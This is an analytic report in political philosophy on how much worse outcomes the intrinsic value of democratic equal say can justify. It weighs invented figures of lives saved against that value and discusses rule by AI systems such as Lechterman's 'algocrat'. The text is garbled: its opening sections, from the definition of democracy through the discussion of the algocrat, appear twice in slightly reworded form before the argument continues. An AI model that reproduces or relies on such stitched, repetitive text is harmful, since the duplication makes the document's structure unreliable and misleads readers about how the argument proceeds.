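# How Much Worse Outcomes the Intrinsic Value of Democracy Can Justify

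## What democracy's intrinsic value is and what it is weighed against

Democracy is a way of making collective decisions in which the members of a group count as equals at some essential stage, most often by casting one vote each. This definition is close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*. It fits a family or a trade union as well as a state, and it leaves open whether democracy is good. People who think democracy is good usually give two kinds of reasons, some about its results and some about its procedure. On results, Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. The usual explanation is that politicians who face elections have an incentive to feed people. On procedure, democracy gives citizens an equal say, meaning an equal opportunity to influence political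 decisions, and many philosophers hold that this matters whatever is decided.

Democracy's instrumental value is the value it has because of its results, and its intrinsic value is any value it has apart from them. Hardly anyone denies that results matter, and a few philosophers, including Richard Arneson, think nothing else does. Some other arrangement might produce better results than democratic choice, and the outcome gap is the difference between the two in welfare, rights or lives. If an equal say is valuable in itself, it is worth accepting some outcome gap to keep it, and the question is how large a gap.

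### Where the value is supposed to come from

The standard comparison for democracy's intrinsic value is friendship. Someone who keeps a friend only for what the friend can do for her does not really have a friend. But Ziliotti (2020) points out in *Democracy's Value* that valuing a friend for his own sake does not mean valuing him above everything else. Intrinsic value is in this sense a pro tanto good, meaning that it always counts for something but other goods can outweigh it. Calling democracy's value intrinsic therefore does not imply that it is supreme or that it cannot be traded off against other goods.

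There are three main grounds in the literature for democracy's intrinsic value. Peter Singer argued from fairness in 1973 that people who disagree about how to run their common life are each in effect claiming to be its dictator, and that an equal vote is a fair compromise among those claims. Niko Kolodny argues from equal status that a person with more power than others to direct the use of force over them ranks above them, so a society without ranks has to share that power equally. Thomas Christiano argues from public equality that people judge one another's interests with so much bias and error that they need institutions in which they can see that they count as equals, and that when they disagree, only an equal say lets them see this.

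None of these grounds entitles citizens to live under their own will alone. Estlund (2019) argues in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that a right to be subject only to one's own will would be a right against democracy too, since every voter lives under laws that other voters made. Democracy instead offers symmetry, meaning that nobody has legal power over you that you do not also have over them.

All three accounts explain democracy's value by pointing to something else, such as fairness or a society without ranks, and Ziliotti asks how a thing can be valuable in itself for the sake of something else. She answers by distinguishing further kinds of value. A wing, for example, has value as part of an aeroplane, which is different from causing something good. She reads the equal-status account in a similar way, with democracy as a necessary part of a society of equals. This report counts such value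 as intrinsic because the contrast that matters here is with the value of democracy's results. But a part's value depends on the whole, so if a society could remain a society of equals without democracy, the equal-status account would give no reason to keep democracy.

### Justification, authority, legitimacy

Kolodny's two-part article *Rule Over None* (2014) distinguishes three questions that discussions of democracy tend to conflate. In a country that sets its speed limits by vote, the question of justification is why the country should have institutions of that kind at all. The question of authority is why a driver who voted for a higher limit has a duty to obey the lower one. The question of legitimacy, which concerns the use of force, is what makes it permissible for the police to fine her if she does not.

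Philosophers use the term "legitimate authority" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats permissible coercion and a duty to obey as two concepts of it, and adds a stronger one, a right to rule, under which citizens owe their obedience to the authority. The distinctions still hold, since someone may think democracy is the best form of government and yet deny that anybody has a duty to obey its decisions.

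The question of how much worse outcomes may be has at least two versions, one about replacing democratic institutions and one about defying a particular decision, and answering one does not automatically answer the other. If some alternative to democracy would govern much better, that is a reason to consider changing the institutions, but it does not follow that a minister who knows the better policy may ignore last month's vote, or that citizens would have to obey her if she did. Conversely, a single law may be so bad that nobody need obey it, while the legislature that passed it remains well worth keeping.

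### The missing weight

Defenders of democracy's intrinsic value mostly do not say even roughly how much of it there is. Kolodny explicitly seeks a pro tanto justification of democracy and sets aside how heavily it weighs against other reasons. Christiano holds that the duty to treat fellow citizens publicly as equals, and so to abide by democratic decisions, normally has some pre-eminence, which rules out very light weights but not much else. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, proposes six tests for any plan to give an artificial agent a governing role. He mentions the intrinsic value of democratic participation as a plausible further test but leaves it out, preferring conditions that people already expect bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts to meet.

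A philosopher can reasonably show that democracy has intrinsic value without showing how much. But two people may then agree on every argument for that value and still disagree about whether to give democracy up.

Estlund, himself a defender of democracy, finds an absolute requirement of democracy implausible because it would oblige a country to reject an alternative that was better for every person in it. He notes that any strong requirement, even one short of absolute, faces the same challenge. Kolodny would need to explain why avoiding a degree of social hierarchy is worth forgoing much better and more just decisions. John Rawls, who gave the equal basic liberties strict priority over other social goods, would need to explain why those liberties may not yield to an arrangement that would be significantly more just over time. Estlund's own theory requires a political order to be acceptable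 to all qualified points of view, and he asks why we should insist on this if many of those views are mistaken and the requirement rules out better government.

He sees two ways to reply. A democrat can argue that the relevant kind of equality outweighs the rival's better decisions, or that democracy makes good enough decisions to shrink the rival's advantage. The replies are compatible, but only the first involves a claim about the weight of equal say. The second leaves open how large a gap in decision quality a democrat would accept, though it may be a good way to defend democracy in practice as long as the gap stays small.

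### Rule by the more competent

Estlund calls democracy's rival epistocracy, which Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines as rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. Plato's philosopher-kings are an ancient example. John Stuart Mill wanted every adult to have a vote and the better educated to have several. The most debated modern proposal is Jason Brennan's. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that citizens have a right to competent government, that universal suffrage violates this right, and that a country should in most cases restrict the vote to the sufficiently competent.

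Estlund defines epistocracy more narrowly, as a system with an unusually high competence threshold for voting. This definition usefully shows that democrats already accept some threshold, since no democracy lets small children vote, so they need a reason not to set it higher.

The best-known objection to human epistocracy, the demographic objection, is that any test of expertise will tend to select people of similar background, whose shared biases then distort the results. Another is that ranking citizens insults them. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI epistocracy, in which the ruler is an AI system more likely to decide correctly than any humans, alone or together. This view is understandable, since an AI system does not belong to the educated class and its rule would not place one citizen above another. However, its training data may well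 favour some groups' views, which is a version of the demographic objection.

Lechterman puts the resulting challenge most directly in his 2024 chapter *The Perfect Politician*. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It takes citizens' preferences into account but does not have to follow them. He supposes that it gets dramatically better results than democracy, and that it creates no ruling class because it does not live among the citizens or collect privileges. Lechterman says a consistent instrumentalist would then have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation. More surprisingly, those who value democracy for the sake of social equality may have no answer either, because the algocrat leaves citizens as equal to one another as before.

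I think this last step holds against some accounts of equality and fails against others.

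## What democracy's intrinsic value is and what it is weighed against

Democracy is a way of making collective decisions in which the members of a group count as equals at some essential stage, most often by casting one vote each. This is close to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, which applies to families and trade unions as well as states and leaves open whether democracy is good. People who think it is good usually give two kinds of reasons, one about its results and the other about its procedure. On results, Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. The usual explanation is that politicians who face elections have an incentive to respond to the poor. The procedure gives citizens an equal say, meaning an equal opportunity to influence political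 decisions, and many philosophers hold that this matters whatever the citizens decide.

Democracy's instrumental value is the value it has because of its results, and its intrinsic value is whatever value it has apart from them. Hardly anyone denies that results matter, and a few philosophers, including Richard Arneson, think that nothing else does. Some other arrangement might produce better results than democratic choice, and the difference, in welfare, rights or lives, is the outcome gap. If an equal say is valuable in itself, then it is worth accepting some outcome gap to keep it, and the question is how large a gap.

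### Grounds for valuing the procedure

Democracy's intrinsic value is usually compared to that of friendship. A person who keeps a friend only for what the friend can do for her does not really have a friend, but other things or people may sometimes matter more than a friend does, as Ziliotti (2020) points out in *Democracy's Value*. Intrinsic value is in this sense a pro tanto good, meaning that it always counts for something but other goods can outweigh it. It therefore need not be supreme or exempt from trade-offs, though people sometimes take the word "intrinsic" to imply this.

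Philosophers often give three grounds for democracy's intrinsic value. On Peter Singer's fairness account, from 1973, people who disagree about how to run their common life are each in effect claiming to be its dictator, and an equal vote is a fair compromise among those claims. On the equal-status account, which Niko Kolodny defends, anyone with more power than others to direct the use of force over them ranks above them, so a society without ranks has to share that power equally. On Thomas Christiano's public-equality account, people judge one another's interests with so much bias and error that they need institutions in which they can see that they count as equals, and when they disagree, only an equal say lets them see this.

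In a democracy, nobody has legal power over you that you do not also have over them. This symmetry does not mean that citizens live under their own will alone. Estlund (2019) argues in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that a right to be subject only to one's own will would be a right against democracy too, since every voter lives under laws that other voters made.

All three accounts explain democracy's intrinsic value by pointing to something else, such as fairness or a society without ranks. Ziliotti asks how a thing can be valuable in itself for the sake of something else, and part of her answer is to distinguish further kinds of value. A wing, for example, has value as part of an aeroplane, and she reads the equal-status account in a similar way, with democracy as an essential part of a society of equals. This report counts such value as intrinsic too, because the contrast that matters here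 is with the value of democracy's results. But a part's value depends on the whole, so if a society could remain a society of equals without democracy, the equal-status account would give no reason to keep democracy. This will matter when the report turns to AI.

### Justification, authority, legitimacy

Kolodny's two-part article *Rule Over None* (2014) distinguishes three questions that discussions of democracy tend to conflate. Suppose a country sets its speed limits by vote. The question of justification is why it should have institutions of that kind at all. The question of authority is why a driver who voted for a higher limit has a duty to obey the lower one. The question of legitimacy, which concerns the use of force, is what makes it permissible for the police to fine her if she exceeds it.

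Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats permissible coercion and a duty to obey as two concepts of "legitimate authority", and adds a stronger one, a right to rule that citizens must respect. But the questions are distinct, since someone may think democracy is the best form of government and still deny that anyone has a duty to obey its decisions.

The question of how much worse outcomes democracy can justify has at least two versions, one about replacing democratic institutions and one about defying a particular decision, and answering one does not settle the other. If some alternative to democracy would govern much better, that is a reason to consider changing the institutions. It does not follow that a minister who knows the better policy may ignore last month's vote, or that citizens would have to obey her if she did. Conversely, a law may be so bad that nobody need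 obey it, even though the legislature that passed it is well worth keeping.

### The missing weight

Defenders of democracy's intrinsic value mostly do not say even roughly how much of it there is. Kolodny seeks a pro tanto justification of democracy and sets aside how heavily it weighs against other reasons. In Christiano's view, the duty to treat fellow citizens publicly as equals, and so to abide by democratic decisions, normally has some pre-eminence, which rules out little beyond very light weights. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, proposes six tests for any plan to give an artificial agent a governing role. He mentions the intrinsic value of democratic participation as a plausible further test but leaves it out, preferring conditions that people already expect of unelected bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts.

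A philosopher can legitimately show that a consideration counts without showing how much it counts. But two people may then agree on every argument for the intrinsic value of democracy and still disagree about whether to give democracy up.

Estlund, a defender of democracy, finds an absolute requirement of democracy implausible because it would oblige a country to reject an alternative that was much better for everyone in it. He notes that any strong requirement, even one short of absolute, faces the same challenge. Kolodny would have to explain why avoiding a degree of social hierarchy is worth forgoing much better and more just decisions. John Rawls, who gave the equal basic liberties strict priority over other social goods, would have to explain why those liberties may not yield to an arrangement that would be significantly more just over time. Estlund's own theory requires that a political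 order be acceptable to all qualified points of view, and he asks why we should insist on that when many of those points of view are mistaken and insisting means forgoing better government.

He thinks a democrat can reply that the relevant kind of equality outweighs the better decisions, or that democracy makes good enough decisions to shrink the rival's advantage. The two replies are compatible. The second may be a good way to defend democracy in practice while the gap stays small, but it doesn't establish how large a gap one would accept.

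### Rule by the more competent

Estlund calls democracy's rival epistocracy. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines it as rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. Plato's philosopher-kings are an ancient example. John Stuart Mill wanted every rational adult to have a vote and the better educated to have several. More recently, Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that citizens have a right to competent government, that universal suffrage violates it, and that in most cases only sufficiently competent citizens should vote.

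Estlund's own definition is narrower, covering only systems with an unusually high competence threshold for voting. It is useful because it shows that democrats already accept some threshold. They do not let small children vote, so they need a reason not to set the threshold higher.

One democratic objection to human epistocracy is the demographic objection, that any test of expertise will tend to select people of similar background, whose shared biases then make decisions worse. Another is that ranking citizens insults them. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI epistocracy, in which the ruler is an AI system more likely to decide correctly than any humans, alone or together. This is plausible because an AI system does not belong to the educated class, and its rule need not place one citizen above another. But its training data may well favour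 some groups' views, which is a version of the demographic objection.

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* (2024) puts this challenge most directly. It imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. The algocrat has data on citizens' preferences but is not bound by them. It gets far better results than democracy and creates no ruling class, since it does not live among the citizens or collect privileges. Lechterman says a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to hand it power. More surprisingly, those who value democracy for the sake of social equality may have no answer either, because the algocrat need not disturb citizens' equal standing with one another.

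How far this holds depends on the account of equality. If only equal political power mattered, algocracy would achieve it perfectly, since no citizen would have any. That is a good reason to care about having a say as well as about its being equal. Public equality seems to provide a stronger objection to algocracy, because it requires that people can see that they count as equals. Rost observes that citizens under a system far beyond their understanding may be unable to tell whether it treats them as equals, even if it does. On Philip Pettit's republican theory, a person is unfree whenever another agent could interfere with her at will, so citizens would be unfree under even a perfectly benevolent algocrat. Estlund's symmetry is also lost, at least if an AI system can have power over people.

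So democracy still has something in its favor. Donahue suggests that it gives a people the opportunity to build its own record of moral achievement. Lechterman considers alienation, the concern that citizens may be unable to see the social world as their own making if its laws don't come from their own agency. He calls the weight of this interest "unclear" and adds that many people might trade it away for a dramatic reduction in injustice. The question is how much the remaining loss would matter if an AI system governed much better and set nobody above anybody else.

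The condition about a ruling class matters a great deal, because somebody has to build and maintain such a system, and if a company or a ministry could steer it, the old objection to oligarchy would apply in full. The condition removes that objection, so the value of equal say can be considered on its own.

### Advice and decision

An AI system that advises a government differs from one that governs. Rost uses a scheme that sorts arrangements by whether their authority is binding and whether the process behind it is democratic, and he focuses on those that are binding and undemocratic. He also draws on what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of inferring "she may give me orders" from "she knows better". For example, a patient may refuse an operation even though the doctor knows more.

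Delegation lies between these. Legislatures hand interest rates to central banks, and most democrats do not mind, because the legislature can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. Voters could hand decisions to an AI system on the same terms. Rost worries that if the difference in capability were large enough, the AI would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood the AI, and the legislature might keep only a formal power to take decisions back.

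The distinction changes how one should measure the outcome gap. Citizens keep their full formal say when they receive advice, so the benefits of advice count in democracy's favor. If voters adopted every good recommendation, the gap would be zero. The value of equal say therefore has to be weighed only against the harm that remains when citizens have the recommendations and choose something else.

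### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI system recommends policy in a country of 50 million citizens, and voters and their representatives reject some of its recommendations. If the recommendations were binding, fewer people would die each year for 30 years: 50 fewer in a small version of the case, 5,000 in a middle version and 100,000 in a large one. Each person who dies loses 30 years of life. These figures are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that the system is as reliable as it seems, the population stays constant, and everyone faces the same risk.

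| Deaths averted each year | Yearly risk removed per citizen | Deaths averted over 30 years | Life-years saved | Average gain per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 45,000 | about 8 hours |
| 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 4.5 million | about 33 days |
| 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 3 million | 90 million | about 22 months |

The extreme cases illustrate two ways a view can go wrong. Fanaticism is keeping to a value, or to a tiny chance of securing it, no matter how much else is lost. A democrat who would keep the vote even if it meant losing three million lives, or any larger number, is a fanatic in this sense. An intrinsic account collapses when democracy's supposed intrinsic value never changes a decision that matters. Someone who praises equal say but would give it up for eight hours of life per person comes close to this. The middle case is harder. Losing 150,000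 lives is a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, yet for each citizen it amounts to a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, and it is not obvious that people who care about governing themselves would be foolish to accept that risk.

The discussion begins with the arguments about weighing, tie-breaking, thresholds, absolute priority, and choice under moral uncertainty. It then covers the evidence, which includes the errors of actual democracies and the harm those errors do to people without a vote, cross-national data, the reliability of AI advice, the history of emergency powers, and experiments on the trade-offs people would accept.

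## Weighing equal political say against welfare and lives

On the pluralist view, equal say and good results both matter, so a country choosing how to govern itself has to compare them. Let V be the value of the equal say that citizens would lose by moving to the best alternative, and let G be the outcome gap, meaning how much better the results would be under that alternative, in the same unit and over the same period. The country should keep democracy if V is at least as large as G and switch otherwise. Few people write this comparison down, but anyone who calls democracy's intrinsic value pro tanto, meaning that it counts but can be outweighed, accepts some version of it.

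V includes only what citizens would lose. If an AI system's recommendations became binding only for road safety, citizens would keep their say over everything else, so V would be far smaller than the value of democracy as a whole.

Any common unit will do, and life-years suit the invented country of 50 million. Suppose a year of equal say matters as much for each citizen as 0.001 life-year, or about nine hours of life, which is also an invented figure. Across 50 million citizens, that is equivalent to 50,000 life-years a year. Each averted death saves 30 life-years, so V equals G when the alternative would avert 50,000 ÷ 30, or about 1,667, deaths a year.

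| Deaths averted each year | Outcome gap in life-years a year | Result if each citizen's say is worth nine hours a year | Value of each citizen's say at which V equals G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,500 | Keep democracy | 16 minutes a year |
| 5,000 | 150,000 | Move to the alternative | 26 hours a year |
| 100,000 | 3 million | Move to the alternative | 22 days a year |

The last column does not depend on the nine-hour figure. Someone who would keep democracy even if it meant 100,000 more deaths a year has to think that a year of equal say is worth at least 22 days of life for every citizen. Someone who would give it up to save 50 lives a year has to think it is worth less than 16 minutes of life for every citizen. Both valuations are hard to believe, while 26 hours a year is not absurd, though not obviously right either.

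### Why results still matter to an intrinsic account

A democrat might reject the comparison because, if the case for equal say does not rest on results, an alternative's better results may seem irrelevant.

Estlund answers with an analogy to paternalism, which he defines broadly as interfering with a person's choices to improve them. Adults have a right against this, and the right does not depend on their choosing well. But small children fall below a threshold of competence, and their parents can prevent serious mistakes, so parents may interfere. A right can therefore have a non-instrumental basis and still lapse when competence is low enough. Estlund calls this limit the competence gap proviso and asks why the right against unequal legal power should not have one too.

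The political case is in one way worse for the democrat, because a person's vote helps to make laws that other people must obey, whereas her choice of diet mostly affects her. Estlund concludes that her claim to her share of ruling power is much weaker than her claim to run her own life. But he allows that the right against unequal power may be more robust than the right against paternalism. When a democracy passes a paternalistic law, everyone has an equal part in making it and is subject to it, so nobody has unequal legal power. Exceptions to the right against paternalism therefore do not show that the right against unequal power has exceptions too.

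This argument succeeds in its modest aim of showing that intrinsic accounts need an answer to epistocracy. It also suggests that the pluralist formula is incomplete, because G measures only how much better the alternative would do, and how badly voters decide may matter too. By analogy, a competent adult does not lose her right against interference just because someone else is more competent.

Estlund also compares the problem to the levelling-down objection, on which it is perverse to value equality that leaves everyone worse off. The comparison is strongest if equal say is an impersonal good. If having a say is good for each citizen, which is the assumption behind the nine hours, then keeping democracy gives everyone something, and the question is again how much it gives them.

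### Population, time and ceilings

The calculation multiplies the value of one citizen's say by the number of citizens. If the number of deaths the alternative would avert is also proportional to population, population cancels out. A say worth nine hours then justifies tolerating a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 30,000 in both Iceland and India.

But perhaps democracy's value belongs to the society and does not grow with its size. Suppose democracy is worth 50,000 life-years a year in any country. A country of 5 million could then tolerate a yearly risk of death of 1 in 3,000 per person to keep it, and a country of 500 million could tolerate only 1 in 300,000. The larger country would give up democracy more readily, which is strange but would follow if the value of a say lay in control over decisions. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), points out that each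 voter gains only a tiny share of control over many other people's lives. With more voters, each share shrinks and the total stays about the same.

If the value lies in equal standing, it is not diluted in this way. Estlund distinguishes power over outcomes, which people can have more or less of, from symmetry of legal power, which is a pattern that can hold as fully among 50 million people as among 50. It is therefore more natural to count the value once for each citizen. One might even count it once for each pair of citizens who stand as equals. V would then grow with roughly the square of the population, and a country ten times as large could tolerate ten times the risk per person.

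On some accounts, V might be close to zero when the alternative is an AI system that no citizen controls. Viehoff argues that people should obey democratic decisions because nobody has more say in them than anyone else, and that for this purpose it does not matter whether each person has any say at all. He allows that citizens could also secure equal control by flipping coins, taking turns or submitting disputes to an impartial third party. His argument concerns the duty to obey, and he leaves room for other reasons to value democratic institutions. But this argument alone would give a democrat little reason to prefer democracy to rule by an impartial AI.

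If a citizen gains nine hours' worth of value from each year of equal say, then thirty years of democracy are worth thirty times as much as one, and thirty years of the same outcome gap do thirty times as much harm. The comparison therefore comes out the same way after thirty years as after one, but a growing gap can change the result. A gap that starts at 500 deaths a year and widens by a tenth each year passes 1,667 deaths a year after 13 years.

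Now suppose instead that belonging to a self-governing people is a status citizens either have or lack, and that its value does not grow with time. Suppose it is worth 11 days of life in total to each citizen, which is what nine hours a year add up to over 30 years. Across all citizens, that is 1.5 million life-years. With a gap of 5,000 deaths a year, the life-years lost would reach that total in ten years. With a gap of 100,000 it would take six months, and with a gap of 50 it would take a thousand years. If the country expected a gap of 5,000 deaths a year to last thirty years, it should give up democracy at the start rather than in year ten, because the lives lost in the meantime could not be recovered. If it expected the gap to close within five years, it should keep democracy.

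Even on the one-off reading, democracy would justify tolerating some deaths every year, because new citizens keep acquiring the status. If people live for 80 years and the population stays constant, 625,000 new citizens acquire it each year, and at about 11 days each this adds 18,750 life-years a year. In the long run democracy would then justify tolerating about 625 deaths a year, fewer than 1,667.

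Viehoff gives another reason not to count democracy's value year by year. He says that equal control matters over the whole course of a relationship, not at each moment. Friends who take turns choosing the restaurant are equals even though only one of them decides tonight. The loss from a short interruption of democracy might then be very small, and the loss from a permanent one might be much greater than the sum of its yearly losses.

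The remaining question is whether V has a ceiling. Bengtson and Nielsen, in *Having Enough of a Say*, distinguish equality, which concerns how much people have relative to one another, from sufficiency, which concerns whether everyone has enough. Equality is satisfied even if everyone has nothing. If having enough of a say is what matters, a ceiling for each citizen is natural, since more influence than enough would add little. But the total can still grow without limit as citizens are added. If each person's say is worth nine hours a year, V could justify 100,000 extra deaths a year indefinitely in a democracy of 3 billion people. A ceiling on the total would prevent this, but it would also make democracy worth no more to 3 billion people than to some much smaller number.

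### Small losses and deaths

If the alternative would save 50 lives a year, V is 33 times as large as G. Yet no citizen would lose more than nine hours' worth of say a year, while each of the 50 people who die would lose 30 years of life. Many philosophers deny that trivial losses to many people can together outweigh one person's death. It would be wrong, for example, to let someone die to spare any number of others a mild headache. If losing one's say is like a headache, then V cannot outweigh even one preventable death.

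The best reply is that everyone in the example faces the same risk, so each citizen can compare gains and losses within her own life. The alternative would spare her a one-in-a-million yearly risk of losing 30 years, which is worth about 16 minutes, but she would lose political say worth nine hours. She has reason to refuse for her own sake, so refusing doesn't sacrifice one person for the convenience of others. People make similar trades when they drive across town to see a friend.

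This reply fails if the deaths are concentrated. Suppose all 50 deaths each year occur in a group of 5,000 people with a rare disease. Each member then faces a yearly risk of 1 in 100, and the alternative would be worth about 110 days of life to her every year. The total V is still 33 times the total G, but the group can reasonably complain that others are keeping their say by leaving its members at risk. Weighing totals is therefore a poor guide unless the risks are spread fairly evenly.

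A democrat could also deny that losing one's political say is a small loss. People have died for the right to vote, so some valued it at far more than nine hours a year. But they were mostly fighting governments that treated them badly, and often they lacked a vote that others had. Their sacrifices are weak evidence of what a say is worth when the alternative is a government that rules well and gives nobody a vote.

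David Enoch argues in *Politics and suffering* that the stakes in politics, in terms of serious suffering, are usually so high that they almost always outweigh anything else. In a 2021 draft, he cares more about having governments that cause a little less serious suffering than about lofty criteria for the legitimacy of states. This is a useful corrective to theories that leave out the harm bad policy does to people. But the stakes are high partly because states are large, and if the value of equal say also grows with the number of citizens, a large total of suffering is weak evidence that suffering matters more. A gap of 5,000 deaths a year is only 26 hours of life per citizen. Suffering would almost always outweigh equal say only if equal say had very little value per person, or if its value did not add up across people as suffering does.

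### Balancing by democratic values

One way to avoid converting a say into life-years is to judge procedures and outcomes by the same democratic values, as Brettschneider (2005) does in *Balancing Procedures and Outcomes Within Democratic Theory*. He imagines a judge who must decide whether to strike down a referendum result and wants only to make the most democratic decision. One colleague would always uphold the majority, and another would always strike down a result that conflicted with democratic values. Brettschneider rejects both positions because each colleague has decided before looking at the case.

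He thinks voting has intrinsic value because it lets citizens exercise their autonomy and treats them as equals by counting their votes equally. But a majority can also violate autonomy and equality. His main example is Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 1967. In his view, overriding a majority is always a loss to democracy, and a court may do it only if preventing the bad outcome is at least as great a gain to democracy. Even then, he thinks it would have been better if the majority had made the right decision.

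Brettschneider also argues against people who grant that procedures and outcomes both have weight but always put one of them first. Suppose a town limits the brightness of holiday lights, which slightly restricts its residents' freedom of expression. If outcomes always came first, a court would have to strike the rule down, however trivial the restriction. If procedures always came first, the ban on interracial marriage would have to stand. Anyone who grants that both have weight needs a further argument to show that no amount of one could outweigh even a little of the other. This seems right, though somebody might supply that argument.

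But his method covers only part of the outcome gap. He counts an outcome as undemocratic when it undermines citizens' status as free and equal, and 5,000 avoidable road deaths spread evenly over the population do not obviously undermine anyone's status as an equal citizen. One could reply that the dead have lost all their autonomy, but then one must say how much autonomy a life contains compared with a vote, which brings back the problem of conversion.

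Critics asked Brettschneider whether his view would allow a benevolent dictator who protected everyone's rights. He answers that a dictator's decisions may be more or less democratic in content, but that dictatorship ignores the value of actual people making decisions and so lacks an essential part of democratic legitimacy. He contrasts dictatorship with judicial review, which lets a legislature debate and rewrite a law that a court has struck down. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could only send decisions back for reconsideration would take away less of citizens' say than one that made the decisions.

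Brettschneider's use of "essential" is ambiguous. It could mean that no improvement in outcomes would justify a dictator, but then he stops weighing democracy against outcomes where the difference in outcomes may be largest. If he means only that dictatorship always involves a loss, he has not said how large the loss is.

### Disagreement about facts and about justice

The value of equal say may also depend on the kind of disagreement citizens have, as Valentini argues in *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*. Disagreement about justice is thin when people agree on what would make a claim true but dispute whether it is true, as when two utilitarians argue about whether a tax raises average welfare. It is thick when they also disagree about what would make the claim true, as when a utilitarian argues with someone who thinks justice depends on God's commands. She sets aside unreasonable positions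 that are plainly incompatible with equal respect for persons, such as a defence of slavery.

Her example of thin disagreement is a group of friends splitting a long restaurant bill before their film starts. They each get a different figure, so they defer to Jacopo, who is very good at arithmetic. This insults nobody, because they all want the right answer. She thinks that if disagreements about justice were like this, it would be reasonable to let experts rule, and democracy would be useful at most for finding the right answer or preventing abuses of power.

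When disagreement is thick, people don't agree on who the experts are. Imposing one contestable view of justice would disregard the reasons of the people who reject it. Valentini thinks that discussion followed by a majority vote comes closest to justifying decisions to everyone, because it produces the result that most people accept. On her view, democracy in these conditions has intrinsic value as part of what justice requires.

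In the formula, V is zero for thin disagreements and positive for thick ones. Whether a vaccination scheme would prevent 5,000 deaths is a thin question, at least among people who accept ordinary medical evidence, but whether the state should make it compulsory is usually a thick one. An AI system could take over the predictions to prevent even 50 deaths, with no loss of intrinsic value, while citizens decided what to do with them. Valentini notes that democracies already work somewhat like this. Elected officials decide whether to make unemployment a priority, and they often leave the choice of means to economists.

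The formula faces a real difficulty because G is uncontroversial only where disagreement is thin. Judging an AI system's policies better all things considered requires some standard for trading lives against liberty, money or religious duty, and citizens whose disagreement is thick do not share one. Nearly everyone's standard counts deaths as bad, so the gap does not disappear, but these citizens also dispute its size.

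One reason to doubt Valentini's account is that having experts impose the right answer might wrong people even when disagreement is thin, much as a doctor wrongs a patient by treating her against her will. Valentini replies that a patient's health is her own business, whereas justice concerns what people owe one another, so enforcing it is not disrespectful. This reply works best if the experts are right and people can tell that they are.

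The other is that her account changes abruptly between thin and thick disagreement. Under thin disagreement, equal say has no value in itself, and under thick disagreement she calls basic rights and democracy "lexically prior" to contestable claims about justice. Actual disputes mix the two kinds, and it is hard to see why a little disagreement about first principles should make so much difference. The value of an equal say more plausibly rises as disagreement deepens. But her list of basic rights includes life and minimal subsistence, so she need not accept unlimited deaths to preserve equal say. She could count a policy that let 100,000 people die each year as a failure to protect basic rights, which constrain what a majority may do.

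### Fixing the weight

None of these writers puts a number on equal say. Valentini explains when equal say has intrinsic value and what it takes priority over, but not how much value it has. Brettschneider responds to the charge of vagueness by arguing that ease of decision is not the chief virtue of a political theory. Researchers could ask people what they would pay or give up for elections, but the answers would measure how much people want a say, and people can undervalue their standing just as they can undervalue their health.

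One can also work backwards from judgments about cases. Someone who is sure that 50 deaths a year would not justify giving up democracy, but that 100,000 would, must value a citizen's say at between 16 minutes and 22 days of life a year. This range is wide, with the upper figure 2,000 times the lower, but judgments about further cases can narrow it. The resulting weight cannot justify the judgments it came from, but it can reveal inconsistencies among them. A person who would accept a given risk for the sake of democracy in a country of 50 million but not in one of 10 million needs to explain how the value grows with population. A person who would accept it for one year but not for thirty may be treating equal say as a one-off status.

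A range of weights is often enough to decide. If a year of equal say is worth between an hour and a day of life, V equals G at a gap of between about 190 and 4,600 deaths a year. A country should then keep democracy at a gap of 50 deaths a year and give it up at a gap of 5,000, even if no one has settled on an exact weight. Only gaps between about 190 and 4,600 remain undecided, so how much the lack of an exact weight matters depends partly on how large the actual gaps are.

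Brettschneider models decisions without exact weights on the practice of the US Supreme Court. The Court presumes that an ordinary law is valid, but if a law infringes a basic right, the Court presumes it invalid unless its defenders show a compelling interest. A democrat could similarly presume in favour of the vote and require advocates of an alternative to show that the gap in outcomes is large and well established. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, though someone still has to decide how large the gap must be.

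Citizens will disagree about that as well. They have no agreed account of what would make one weight correct, so their disagreement looks thick, and Valentini's reasoning would then leave the weight to a vote. Voters would be setting the value of their own say, and the mistakes that produce the outcome gap could also affect how large a gap they tolerate. This objection is not decisive, because patients also decide how much risk to take with their health and can be wrong. But a patient who decides badly mostly harms herself, while voters who overvalue their say impose the extra deaths on everyone who voted the other way.

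## The view that democracy's intrinsic value only breaks ties

When voters overvalue their say, other people suffer the worse results, and Richard Arneson's case against democracy's intrinsic value starts from a similar thought. A vote is a share of power over other people, and he thinks only good results can justify giving anyone such power. This is pure instrumentalism, which sets V, the value of an equal say, at zero. The closest view to it is the tie-breaker view, which sets V barely above zero, so that an equal say matters in itself but any noticeable difference in results outweighs it.

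### Arneson's instrumentalism

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), Arneson defines an instrumentalist as someone who thinks a society should have whichever system of government would bring about the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. He took a similar view of legitimacy in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), where he holds that when a democratic government may rightly coerce its subjects, this is because democracy produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative.

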